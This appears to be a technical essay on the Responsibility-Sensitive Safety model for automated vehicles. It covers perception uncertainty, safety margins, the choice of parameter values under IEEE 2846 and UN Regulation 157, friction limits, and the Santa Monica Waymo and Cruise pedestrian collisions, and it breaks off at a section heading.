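Common perception scores measure how many objects a network finds and how accurately it locates them. These scores do not necessarily reflect danger, since a missed car 200 m behind may count as much as a missed child ahead. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) proposes starting from a safety model and asking how a sensing failure affects the vehicle's safety. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019), Czarnecki and Salay similarly treat perception as a form of measurement and use its uncertainty to set safety requirements.

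*PURSS*, a 2020 extension of RSS by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, objects that RSS "relies on perfect perception". *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) explains the test that follows from their approach. Engineers compare the commands that are permissible in the scene the network reports with those that are permissible in the scene from a more reliable reference. The network creates a potential safety risk if its scene permits a command that the reference scene forbids.

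For example, suppose two cars are travelling 37 m apart, both at 20 m/s. If perception overestimates the front car's speed by 2 m/s, the computed safe distance is 35.1 m and the rear car may accelerate. This creates a risk, because RSS would require the rear car to brake if the speed were measured correctly. If perception underestimates the speed by the same amount, the computed safe distance is 45.1 m. The rear car then brakes earlier than necessary, but the error doesn't allow it to do anything RSS would forbid at the correct speed.

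This test suits a learned planner because it concerns what RSS permits, regardless of what the planner would choose. The review also describes "incurred severity", a measure by Salay and others of how much worse a perception error could make a collision. Calculating it requires knowing how the planner chooses its actions, which is not known for an uninterpretable network. In their case study, Salay and others covered the classification of road users and left undetected objects and wrong positions or speeds to future work.

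The guard can apply the same idea while the car is driving. If the network cannot distinguish whether an object is a pedestrian or a cyclist, the guard could allow only commands permissible in both cases. The car would drive more cautiously when perception was uncertain, provided that the correct classification was among the possibilities.

### Larger margins and risk thresholds

Engineers can increase the safe distance to allow for measurement errors if they know how large those errors can be. For example, if perception may overestimate the gap by up to 2 m and the front car's speed by up to 2 m/s, a car that measures both speeds as 20 m/s needs a measured gap of 47.1 m, compared with 40.4 m under perfect perception. *Unveiling Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Cooperative Learning Based Planning Strategy* (2025) adds the maximum lidar detection error to the distance that cooperating vehicles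 keep, but concedes that the distribution of these errors is unknown in practice.

*VLM-CASE* (2026) adjusts the margin to the conditions. It uses a vision-language model, a neural network that works with both images and text, to help assess them. It also reduces the assumed braking rate on slippery roads. The additional distance is:

Δ = (d₀ + τv)(1 − o)^α

Here v is the car's speed, o is how well it can observe the road ahead, from 0 to 1, and d₀, τ and α are settings. With d₀ at 2 m, τ at 0.5 s and α at 1, a car travelling at 20 m/s would add 3 m to the ordinary RSS distance when o is 0.75 and 6 m when it is 0.5. When o is 1, it would add nothing. But the estimate of visibility is itself learned, so the network could overestimate it in conditions that call for a larger margin.

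A car that leaves a safety margin for every possible error soon becomes impractical. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, an analysis of RSS and vehicle physics, finds that allowing for worst-case variation and uncertainty may greatly restrict what the car can do, and that in some situations safety cannot be guaranteed at all. A particularly difficult case is when road conditions change while the car is already braking hard.

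In *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022) extend RSS to accept a small, stated risk. They choose a distance that has at most a set probability of being shorter than the true safe distance. They tested the method in simulated motorway merging.

Suppose errors in the front car's speed follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. At a measured speed of 20 m/s, a risk threshold of one in a thousand gives a safe distance of 47.5 m, and a threshold of one in a billion gives 53.1 m. The stricter threshold adds only 5.6 m, but the calculation assumes that the normal distribution still describes errors six standard deviations from the average. Real errors may not fit that assumption, because a network that mistakes a reflection for a car is making a different kind of error from its usual one.

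### Statistical bounds on perception

Engineers can study perception errors with a perception error model, which is a statistical model fitted to a perception system's past errors. In simulation, it turns the true scene into one the system might report. This takes much less computing power than simulating the sensors. A good model allows errors to depend on an object's distance and size and on whether it is partly hidden.

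A model of perception errors must also reproduce how long errors last. At 20 m/s, a car travels 2 m if it fails to detect an object for a tenth of a second, and 20 m if it fails for a second. Researchers have constructed errors that barely affect standard perception scores but cause a planner to fail. The main limitation of error models is that they are fitted to past errors and may not include an unfamiliar error that causes a crash.

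Conformal prediction uses past errors to bound the next one, without assuming a particular distribution. Engineers record n errors, sort them from smallest to largest, and choose the acceptable probability α that the next error will exceed the bound. The bound is the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 recorded errors and α at 1%, it is the 990th. Engineers could add this error to the safe distance as a margin, which would cover the next error at least 99% of the time if new scenes came from the same mixture as the recorded ones.

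The method still needs a large amount of data. For α = 10⁻⁹, it gives a finite bound only if n is almost a billion or more. Successive video frames show nearly the same scene, so they are not independent evidence. The guarantee is an average over all scenes, so errors could exceed the bound much more often at night than by day.

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) addresses the more serious problem of missed objects by giving high-probability bounds on how far a robot can travel safely when its perception sometimes misses hazards. More observations raise the expected distance to the nearest undetected hazard, but the paper identifies correlation between observations as the key technical difficulty. A detector that misses an object one time in ten will miss it on all three of three independent looks one time in a thousand, but three looks may be no better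 than one if it misses the object because it has never encountered anything similar.

A car can also estimate its uncertainty as it drives. Hasuo mentions using networks' confidence scores and checking for inconsistencies between different kinds of sensor. But *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) warns that estimated uncertainty is often so high that the car would take corrective action too frequently. It recommends making other, redundant channels responsible for safety. As in the fusion argument, those channels help only if they do not fail for the same reasons.

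### Perception contracts and network verification

A perception contract states how far a network's output may differ from the truth. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (September 2026) uses such contracts to correct the output. The method works out every state of the world that the contract allows for a given output, selects the most dangerous one, and has the controller act as if it were real. The paper proves that the corrected system stays safe in the environments the contract covers, if the network conforms to the contract.

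Suppose a contract limits the error to 2 m in the measured gap and 2 m/s in the measured speed. The network reports a gap of 46 m with both cars at 20 m/s. In the worst case, the real gap is 44 m and the front car is travelling at 18 m/s. RSS would then require 45.1 m, so the rear car brakes even though the reported gap looks safe.

Missed objects are harder to include. When the network reports an empty road, the contract has to rule out an undetected car just ahead. Otherwise the most dangerous possible state always includes such a car, and the self-driving car can never move. The contract therefore needs a claim such as "the network detects every vehicle within 80 m", which the theorem does not prove.

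*Policy Library CBF* (May 2026), a paper on keeping robots safe at runtime, also sets the problem aside. It assumes that perception has already produced a cautious estimate of where the robot can safely go, and it explicitly excludes certifying the perception modules from its scope.

Formal verification of the network itself can fill only part of this gap. Verification software can prove that a network's output stays within given limits for every input in a precisely defined set, such as every version of one photograph in which no pixel's brightness changes by more than a small amount. That can rule out some kinds of fragility, but nobody has a mathematical definition of every image that shows a pedestrian. A proof about small changes to known photographs doesn't cover a person in an unfamiliar costume. Proofs also become harder to compute as networks grow.

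Contracts and margins turn a claim about perception accuracy into a safe distance, and statistical tests can support that claim for common errors. For rare failures to detect an object, the evidence still depends on very large amounts of data or on independent sensing systems.

### When the model exposes no object list

When an end-to-end model does not list the objects around the car, a guard can still measure the car's own speed and compare the model's commands with limits on braking and steering. These checks cover the second premise of the RSS proof and part of the third. The guard cannot calculate a safe distance without information about other road users.

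Patiño Idarraga and colleagues suggest adding detection heads, extra outputs trained to report objects from the network's internal data, without changing how the network drives. The RSS rules could then use the reported objects as input, though engineers would have to test those reports separately. The guard could help if a detection head reported a pedestrian that the planning part of the network ignored, but the guard and the planner would both fail if the internal data contained no trace of the pedestrian.

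A simpler guard could use lidar or radar to find occupied space without identifying what is there. Without a measurement of the speed of the car ahead, it would have to treat that car as stationary and keep a distance of 65.4 m at 20 m/s instead of 40.4 m. Other drivers would keep moving into such a gap. Even that distance would be too short for an oncoming car, for which RSS requires about 131 m. Radar can measure how quickly an object is approaching, which would solve much of the distance problem. The guard would still have to recognize lanes, signs and traffic lights to apply the rules for junctions.

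The remaining option is to give the guard its own perception system, with separate sensors and separately trained networks. The driving model could then stay completely opaque, but the manufacturer would have to build and maintain much of the modular perception that end-to-end designs were meant to replace. The manufacturer would also have to show that the guard's perception is accurate enough for the safe distances the guard calculates, and that the guard does not miss the same objects as the driving model.

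## The assumptions about other road users, and who sets their values

Even a guard with perfect perception can measure only what the car ahead is doing now, such as its speed, and not how hard its driver might brake in the next second. Hasuo points out that nobody can ensure future safety without assumptions about other vehicles. RSS therefore assumes a limit on the front car's braking, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set that limit and the other values in the distance formula.

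If the limit on how hard the front car is assumed to brake is high, few cars will exceed it and the proof will seldom fail, but every car has to keep a longer gap. With no limit, a car would have to treat each vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. A low limit permits shorter gaps, but the proof no longer covers either car if the front car brakes harder than the limit. The choice depends partly on what a society will tolerate. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* describes the values as setting a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness".

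### How much depends on the values

In the running example, both cars travel at 20 m/s, and the rear car reacts within 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². Changing these values has the following effects:

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Response time of 1 s | 56.5 m |
| Own braking of 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |
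| Own braking of 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| No limit on the front car's braking | 65.4 m |
| 1 s, 3 m/s² and 10 m/s² together | 81.7 m |

The rear car's own braking affects the required following distance most here. Lowering its assumed braking rate by 1 m/s² adds more than 18 m, whereas raising the front car's assumed maximum by 2 m/s² adds only 5 m. This helps a safety case, because a manufacturer can measure its own brakes and response time on a test track. But it also gives the manufacturer a reason to claim strong braking. If it claims 6 m/s², its car can follow at little more than half the distance, but must then brake that hard whenever a dangerous situation lasts longer than the response time.

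The limit on the front car's braking is harder to leave to manufacturers, because the driver behind may rely on it and the driver ahead must obey it. Suppose one manufacturer assumes that front cars brake at up to 8 m/s², while another lets its cars brake at up to 10 m/s². When the first company's car follows the second's at 40.4 m, it is 5 m too close, even though each company has kept to its own rules. The two companies would need a common value.

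Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would allow different values for robotic and human drivers, since a robotic car usually reacts faster and can brake more effectively. They would also allow different values for wet, icy or snowy roads. In January 2022, IEEE could point to only two legal precedents for such numbers. A German regulation lets an automated vehicle assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². The UN regulation on automated lane keeping treats any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

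### What IEEE standardised

IEEE 2846-2022, published in April 2022, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that must be considered in any safety-related model (IEEE, 2022). It does not adopt RSS or any other model. An accompanying white paper describes how several models use the assumptions (IEEE, 2023).

The assumptions are limits on motion, and they vary with the situation. The January 2022 overview of the draft gives these examples:

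- When a car follows another road user, its model must assume a limit on how hard that road user brakes.
- When someone is also following the car, the model must assume how quickly that person reacts, how hard they might accelerate and how hard they will at least brake.
- When a pedestrian is crossing, the model must assume limits on their speed, their response time and how quickly they change direction.
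- When something blocks the view at a junction, the model must make assumptions about road users who may be hidden behind it.

In the draft these limits are symbols, without numbers. Two manufacturers could consider the same assumption and choose very different values for it.

The values are supposed to cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which the draft defines as technically possible and having "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This excludes a car that brakes at 50 m/s², but gives little guidance on one that brakes at 9 m/s². If 100,000 connected cars each drive 15,000 km a year, they will record an event that happens once in ten million kilometres about 150 times a year, so its rate is measurable. Someone still has to decide whether an event that rare should lengthen the following distance on every journey.

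The range of values to choose from can be wide, as it is for pedestrian speed. IEEE's working group reviewed 30 technical documents on how road users move. In the studies shown in the overview, people at junctions and crossings walk at average speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 m/s, but the highest running speed is 12.4 m/s, about as fast as any sprinter has ever run. A pedestrian standing 6 m from a car's lane would reach it in four seconds at 1.5 m/s and in half a second at 12.4 m/s, so a car that allowed for the higher speed could hardly drive in a town.

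IEEE 2846 does not cover prediction and perception errors or guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios, according to the working group's own page, IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*. Its scope is therefore more modest than the overview suggests in claiming that only IEEE 2846 provides a framework for acceptable risk. A manufacturer can cite the standard to show that it considered the right assumptions, but needs other evidence that the values it used for them are sound.

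IEEE 3321-2024, a recommended practice published in April 2025 (IEEE, 2025), gives developers ways to identify the relevant scenario and road users, choose values for these assumptions, and update them as the situation changes. Developers then validate the values by analysing how the safety model behaves with them against performance objectives. For RSS, this could mean running the formula on recorded traffic with several braking limits and counting both the collisions and the needless interventions. The practice allows for different objectives, so two developers could follow it and choose different values.

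IEEE 2846a-2025, an amendment to the original standard, adds scenarios and types of road user. IEEE's catalogue lists it as an approved draft, and IEEE (2026) reported in May that the draft was on sale and that the formal version would follow in the summer.

The working group is made up of companies. Eight were active voting members in May 2026 (Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Qualcomm, Nvidia, Uber, Waymo and Zoox), and four more had no vote. Regulators occasionally attend as observers. Mobileye, which had asked for early discussions with regulators about the values, isn't among the voting members.

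### Friction, slopes and worn brakes

A regulator could set the front car's braking limit, but not the grip of the road. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines how this affects the distance formula. Weast worked for Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time and paid for the research, so the criticism comes from people who wanted RSS to work.

Friction limits a car's braking force to the force pressing the car onto the road times the coefficient of friction, which depends on the tyres and the road surface. On level ground, a coefficient of 0.8 allows a deceleration of about 7.8 m/s², and a coefficient of 0.2, typical of a slippery winter road, allows about 2 m/s².

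A downhill slope reduces how hard a car can brake, because the car presses less firmly on the road and gravity pulls it downhill. On a 10% descent, a car with a friction coefficient of 0.8 can still brake at 6.8 m/s², but the limit falls to about 1 m/s² at a coefficient of 0.2, and at 0.1 the car cannot slow down.

Bends use up grip too, because the tyres have to turn the car as well as slow it. Suppose the tyres can supply 6 m/s² in total on a wet road. A car taking a bend of 80 m radius at 20 m/s needs 5 m/s² to follow the curve. The cornering and braking accelerations are at right angles, so about 3.3 m/s² remains for braking, which is less than the 4 m/s² assumed in the running example.

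Braking ability also differs between cars and changes from day to day. Brakes fade when they overheat, and puddles and worn tyres weaken braking further. Better brakes or tyres fitted after purchase can let the car ahead stop faster, which makes it more dangerous to follow. Koopman and colleagues say that most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but doubt that this limit holds for every vehicle on public roads. A car could also stop faster than any brakes allow if it hit a boulder that fell in front of it.

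The danger comes mainly from differences in how hard the two cars can brake. If both could brake at only 1 m/s², the formula would give a safe distance of 30.8 m, which is less than on the dry road in the example. If the rear car could brake at only 1 m/s² while the front car had enough grip to brake at 8 m/s², the rear car would need about 206 m. Koopman and colleagues describe how this can happen on a single stretch of road, when the front car brakes in the cleared tyre tracks while the car behind is slightly to one side with its wheels on ice.

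They calculated safe distances for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of half a second. A selection of their results shows the range:

| Front car's hardest braking | Own car brakes at 0.05 g or more | 0.3 g or more | 0.6 g or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 g | 621.0 m | 25.7 m | 2.2 m |
| 0.6 g | 674.1 m | 78.8 m | 19.3 m |
| 1 g | 695.3 m | 100.1 m | 40.5 m |
| No limit | 727.2 m | 131.9 m | 72.4 m |

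A car that always allowed for the worst case would keep a gap of about 700 m on a dry summer road. The results in the right-hand column are practical only if the car can brake at 0.6 g.

The 2.2 m in the top right corner comes from a corrected version of the formula. The original works only if the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the front car's hardest braking, which may not be true behind a heavy lorry with poor brakes. Koopman and colleagues therefore require a gap large enough to prevent a collision up to the moment when the two speeds are equal, which is when the vehicles are closest. If the front vehicle in the running example could brake at only 4 m/s² and the rear car braked at 8 m/s², the original formula would give a minimum gap of zero and the corrected one 1.9 m.

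### Dividing the operating conditions

They handle the wide range of distances by dividing the ODD into many small regions, which they call micro-ODDs. One might cover flat, dry motorway and another icy hills. The values have known limits within each region, so engineers can apply the RSS proof using only that region's worst case, which they can also test on a track. The car switches between regions as conditions change.

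The car chooses a region by combining what it senses with what it can reasonably expect. Freezing temperatures after rain suggest patches of ice, even if the car has not seen any, and a ball rolling into the street suggests that a child may follow. The car could also test its brakes periodically to check that they still perform as assumed.

Koopman and colleagues anticipate the objection that this only moves the uncertainty elsewhere. They reply that it separates what engineers can prove from what they can only estimate. The proof covers driving within a region, and the estimate is of the probability that the car has picked the right region. They prefer this to putting probability distributions into the distance formula, as Bernhard and colleagues later did for perception errors, because they fear that doing so would lose much of the benefit of a formal proof.

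The separation helps anyone writing a safety case because it creates a distinct claim to test, but that claim is demanding. A car travelling at 25 m/s that classifies the road as dry may follow at 40.5 m, when it needs almost 700 m if its tyres are on ice. Knowing the road's average condition doesn't help much, because braking depends on the small patch of road under each tyre. If a neural network judges the road surface, the choice of region has the same problems as the rest of learned perception. If the surface changes after braking has begun, it is too late to choose a more cautious region. Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of switching between regions to future work.

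### Fitting the values to recorded traffic

Another way to choose values is to look at how people drive. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024), which presents a planner based on an extended version of RSS, cites several such studies, including an analysis of car-following on German motorways and a calibration with recordings of everyday driving. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) describes a calibration on 200 cut-ins recorded in Shanghai. The calibration found that human drivers predicted danger and took preventive action.

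*SafeCast* (2025) is a system that forecasts the movements of other vehicles. It replaces fixed limits on acceleration and braking with estimates based on vehicles' recent movements, so that the limits suit the weather, the road and the style of driving. For motorways it uses a response time of 0.8 seconds, which would raise the distance in the running example to 50 m.

This makes sense for forecasting, where a wrong limit leads to a poorer forecast, but in a guard it could remove the protection. Ten seconds of steady cruising doesn't show how hard a driver would brake for a child. If the limit estimated from the recordings is 5 m/s², the safe distance falls to 25.4 m. If the driver then brakes at 8 m/s², a car following at that distance is 15 m too close in the worst case.

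Fitting the formula closely to the gaps that people leave tends to produce permissive values, because drivers often follow more closely than RSS would allow with cautious ones. Most of those drivers avoid crashing, partly because they look past the car ahead and brake early. A robotic car that copied their gaps without their anticipation would be less safe than they are.

### The driver models in UN Regulation 157

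Regulators can use a model such as RSS without requiring any car to obey it. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, is much narrower than the global rules of June 2026. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway while the driver does something else, and it uses simulated drivers to determine which collisions are preventable. If the simulated driver avoids a collision in a given situation, an automated car must avoid it too.

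A regulator can apply this test to a learned planner without inspecting the network or adding a guard. The values in the driver model then set the standard the car has to meet.

Mattas and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the two models that were in the regulation at the time with RSS and with a model of their own:

| Model | When it brakes | How it brakes |
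|---|---|---|
| Regulation's formula | Time to collision falls below a threshold | 6 m/s² after 0.35 s |
| Competent and careful human driver | Another car starts to cut in and the time to collision is no more than 2 s | Up to 7.6 m/s², after a reaction time of 0.75 s |
| RSS | Both distances are unsafe | Up to 7.6 m/s², after 0.75 s |
| Fuzzy safety model | The gap is shorter than comfortable braking requires | From very gently up to 6 m/s², after 0.75 s |

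The time to collision is the gap divided by the difference in speed. When another car cuts in, the regulation requires an automated car to avoid a collision if this time is longer than a threshold, which is the difference in speed divided by 12 m/s², plus 0.35 s. If the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other car cuts in at 10 km/h, the threshold is about 1.5 s, or a gap of 21 m.

Time to collision ignores how the cars' speeds might change. Mobileye's *Vision Zero* gives an extreme example, in which a car at 10 m/s follows another at 9.99 m/s. An emergency braking system that acts when the time to collision falls to two seconds would not react until the gap was 2 cm. RSS and the fuzzy model both account for how far each car would travel if the front one braked.

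The fuzzy model brakes more gradually than RSS. Take two cars at 20 m/s with the values that Mattas and colleagues chose. The fuzzy model starts to brake very gently when the gap falls below 57 m, and at 30 m it brakes at 2.3 m/s². RSS, with a response time of 0.75 seconds and limits of 6 m/s² on both cars' braking, requires no braking until the gap falls to 23.8 m, and then requires at least 6 m/s².

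In simulated cut-ins at up to 130 km/h, the regulation's models classified similar situations as unpreventable. RSS and the fuzzy model avoided more collisions when the other car was far ahead and moving over slowly, because they reacted before there was an emergency. RSS braked harder than the fuzzy model, so it prevented a few collisions that the fuzzy model did not.

RSS also caused some collisions that the other three models avoided, when a much slower car drifted across from a short distance ahead. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other at 10 km/h, with a gap of 5 m along the road. If each car is 5 m long, the faster one will be completely past in about 1.1 seconds. The slower car needs 1.6 seconds to cover a sideways gap of 1.6 m at 1 m/s, so the two miss each other if the faster car keeps its speed. If the faster car brakes, it stays alongside for longer,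 and the slower car may drive into it.

This is a fair warning to anyone who programs a guard to brake whenever both distances are unsafe, but it applies less to RSS as published. In a cut-in, the basic rule requires the other car to stop moving sideways and does not require the automated car to brake. Mattas and colleagues added braking if the situation stayed dangerous. Under the fifth rule, an evasive manoeuvre has to avoid the collision, which braking would not do here. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) similarly simplifies RSS by having the car brake as soon as both distances are too short.

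Mattas and colleagues then tested the models on highD, a set of drone recordings from six sites on German motorways near Cologne. They selected cut-ins in which the time to collision fell to five seconds or less. The recordings contain no crashes, so a good model should classify all these cases as preventable. The researchers also checked whether the models reacted needlessly to cars that stayed in neighbouring lanes. In three cases they describe, the human driver slowed gently some seconds before the other car reached the lane marking.

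According to the abstract of *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, the fuzzy model was the most suitable of the four, and it went into a proposal to amend the regulation. The fuzzy model's developers were evaluating their own model, used recordings without crashes, and did not calibrate the values of any model. With other values, RSS might have done better or worse.

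They also criticise RSS for allowing only two responses, no braking or full braking. That is true of their simulated driver, which holds a constant speed until the model intervenes. But RSS only sets a minimum, so a planner can slow down gently beforehand.

The values in the regulation's models are as debatable as those of RSS. Mattas and colleagues gave the fuzzy model a comfortable braking rate of 3 m/s². *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), whose version follows Regulation 157, uses 4 m/s². At 20 m/s, this change reduces the distance at which gentle braking starts from 57 m to about 40 m.

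*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) compared the regulation's driver models with real drivers in safety-critical situations. The models did not behave like the competent and careful drivers they are meant to represent.

### What cautious values cost in traffic

Longer gaps reduce how many cars a road can carry. If every car is 5 m long, travels at 20 m/s and keeps exactly the safe distance, one lane carries about 1,590 cars an hour with the values in the running example. With a response time of 1 second, rear-car braking of 3 m/s² and a front-car braking limit of 10 m/s², it carries about 830. The values used by Mattas and colleagues allow about 2,500, but the proof would then fail whenever a front car braked harder than 6 m/s², which many cars can do on a dry road.

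Real traffic would not match these figures exactly, because drivers vary their speed and move into each other's gaps. Still, a regulator who chose very cautious values for every car could halve the capacity of a busy road. If only a few automated cars used those values, the main effect would be other drivers repeatedly cutting in front of them.

*Vision Zero* is Mobileye's response to the worry that making roads safer must slow traffic down. It contrasts RSS with lower speed limits, which affect everyone all the time. Cutting a limit from 50 to 30 km/h makes a journey take about 66% longer. An RSS system intervenes only when a driver is not being careful, and it can brake early and so mildly that most people would hardly notice.

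The reply is persuasive about how the car brakes, but the car still has to keep a long gap. *Vision Zero* proposes limiting how quickly the braking rate can rise, which is more comfortable but takes more room. If braking in the running example builds up by 2 m/s² each second until it reaches 4 m/s², the safe distance is 44.3 m. If it builds up by only 1 m/s² each second, the distance is 62.3 m, even without the initial response time. How often the system intervenes also depends on the assumed values. In dense traffic, where people habitually drive closer than the formula allows, drivers who are careful by local standards would feel it brake repeatedly.

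Mobileye suggests that regulators could set rules for each road using maps built from data that ordinary cars collect. The maps would show road conditions and how people behave there, so regulators could use different assumptions for a school street and a motorway instead of imposing the worst case everywhere. But unless regulators could check the recordings themselves, they would depend on data from companies whose cars benefit from permissive values.

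## Harms the rules permit or do not cover

A car that obeys RSS can still hurt people, however well regulators choose the parameter values. Under the rules, someone else may be responsible for the collision, or the rules may not cover the hazard at all. In either case, a runtime guard that enforces only RSS would not intervene, because the planner has broken no rule.

### A pedestrian who crosses against the light

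Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car has priority, so it may assume she will stay on the pavement and may drive at its normal speed. If she steps out while the car is still at a safe distance, it must brake. If she steps out when the car is closer and it hits her, the car is not responsible.

With the values in the running example, a car travelling at 50 km/h has a safe distance of about 35 m. If the pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead, the car cannot stop in time, because it would need 19 m even if it braked at the limit of 8 m/s² after half a second. If it also has no room to swerve, the fifth rule does not apply and RSS requires nothing more of it.

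Braking would still reduce the impact speed from 50 to about 29 km/h, which might save her life. RSS allows the car to brake here, and most planners would, but an RSS guard would not force it to brake if a learned planner failed to. NVIDIA's Safety Force Field would require the car to brake in this case.

### Children hidden behind parked cars

On a residential street the pedestrian usually has priority, so the car must allow for a child who might run out from behind a parked car. The strictest rule would require the car to be able to stop for any such child. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that the car's camera might not see a child running at 10 km/h until the car was less than 0.3 m from the child's path. With a response time of half a second and braking at 4 m/s², a car can stop within 0.3 m only if it is travelling at about 0.5 m/s or less, slower than walking pace. Shalev-Shwartz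 and colleagues reject this rule as "too defensive", since it could force cars to crawl even when passing 5 m to the side of parked cars.

The December 2017 version of their paper instead says that the car is not responsible for hitting a hidden pedestrian if it meets two conditions:

- Once the pedestrian comes into view, the car does not accelerate, and after the response time it brakes at a_min,brake or harder until it stops or hits the pedestrian.
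- From that moment until the collision, the car's average speed is lower than the pedestrian's.

A car driving straight past a hidden spot, at a sideways distance x, can always meet both conditions if its speed is below

v_max(x) = a_min,brake (−ρ + √(ρ² + 2x / a_min,brake))

The proof compares how far the car and the pedestrian travel in the same time. Suppose the pedestrian appears y metres ahead of the car and x metres to the side. The car travels less far than the pedestrian before any collision if its stopping distance is shorter than (x² + y²)/(2y). This limit is smallest when y equals x, where it equals x. The formula therefore requires the car to be able to stop within its sideways distance from the hidden spot. With the same response time and braking as before, it may pass at about 2.5 m/s (9 km/h) if the spot is 2 m to the side, and at about 4.6 m/s (17 km/h) if it is 5 m to the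 side.

Collisions are still possible at these speeds. If a child appears 1 m ahead of the car and 2 m to the side, and sprints into its path at 5 m/s, both reach the same point after 0.4 seconds, before the car has started to brake. Under RSS, the car is not responsible because the child was moving faster. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect that in such collisions either both will be moving very slowly or the car will be much slower than the pedestrian, in which case common sense would blame the pedestrian. But many people would not blame a small child chasing a ball. The formula still limits the injury, whoever is at fault, by keeping the car's speed low.

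The October 2018 version of the paper relies instead on assumed maximum speeds for hidden road users, which depend on the place and on who has priority. It permits the assumption that a pedestrian behind a parked car will not step into the self-driving car's path. A regulator could set stricter assumptions near schools, but without them this version gives much less protection than the 2017 formula. Anyone who claims that a car complies with RSS therefore has to say which version they mean.

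### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 an empty driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had just got out of the last of five vehicles queueing at a stop sign. She crossed quickly between that vehicle and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car was travelling in the opposite direction at 17 mph (7.6 m/s). It braked but hit her with its front right, and she reported minor injuries.

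The 2017 formula would almost certainly have required a lower speed. With the values used above, a car travelling at 7.6 m/s needs 11 m to stop, so it would have had to pass at least 11 m to the side of the gap between the queueing vehicles. The NTSB does not give the actual distance, but vehicles in neighbouring lanes are normally only a few metres apart. At 3 m, the formula allows 3.3 m/s, or about 7 mph.

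Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to less than 6 mph before hitting her. If it slowed evenly, its average speed was about 5 m/s. Unless she was running faster than that, the car would be responsible under the 2017 definition. The 2018 version would have allowed the car to assume that nobody would step out.

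Waymo also says that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. This is good evidence that the car braked well. But the comparison starts with the human driver already in that situation, so it does not show whether a careful person would have been driving at 17 mph past a queue of cars outside a school. Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that calling such a crash unavoidable can be unconvincing given how a careful and competent driver would have responded to the risks around them.

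In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time. NHTSA notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. RSS could take these warning signs into account only if someone had set stricter parameter values for such places and times.

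### Whether fault is the right test

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that, after a self-driving car kills a little child, society would be satisfied with statistics showing that such cars have half as many accidents as human drivers. But the public might be just as dissatisfied to hear that the car had complied with a formula. This is a problem for RSS by its own standard, because its developers say it formalises people's common-sense judgement, not legal blame. Hasuo nevertheless says that one of the first things people tried to use RSS for was deciding who is liable.

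The developers reply that absolute safety is impossible in traffic, so some limit is necessary, and that responsibility is a limit people already understand.

That reply justifies allowing some collisions, but not ignoring their severity. In the red-light example, the car cannot avoid hitting the pedestrian, but braking would remove about two-thirds of the impact energy. A manufacturer could require its cars to reduce the impact speed whenever a collision is unavoidable. This would not slow normal traffic, and if the cars kept within their usual braking limit, drivers behind could still rely on that limit.

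### The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m underneath it, at up to 7 mph.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month. It explained in its recall report that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull off the road instead of staying where it was.

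Under RSS, the robotaxi would probably not be responsible for the first impact. Another driver caused the woman to land in front of it, and RSS requires no evasive manoeuvre if the car could not have avoided her.

The dragging is harder to judge. A stopped car must not move off while its distance from another road user is unsafe, so a guard that detected her under the car would have kept it still. But the rules are designed to prevent collisions and give no separate instructions for what to do after one. For places without lanes, they even allow two stopped road users to move away from each other, which makes no sense when one is trapped under the other.

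If the sensing state did not include her, a guard would have checked only the surrounding traffic and could have allowed the car to pull over. Pulling over is a standard way for an ADS to make itself safe, and the extended RSS proofs cover doing so without hitting other vehicles. Such a proof could have been correct here without protecting her.

### Passing stopped school buses

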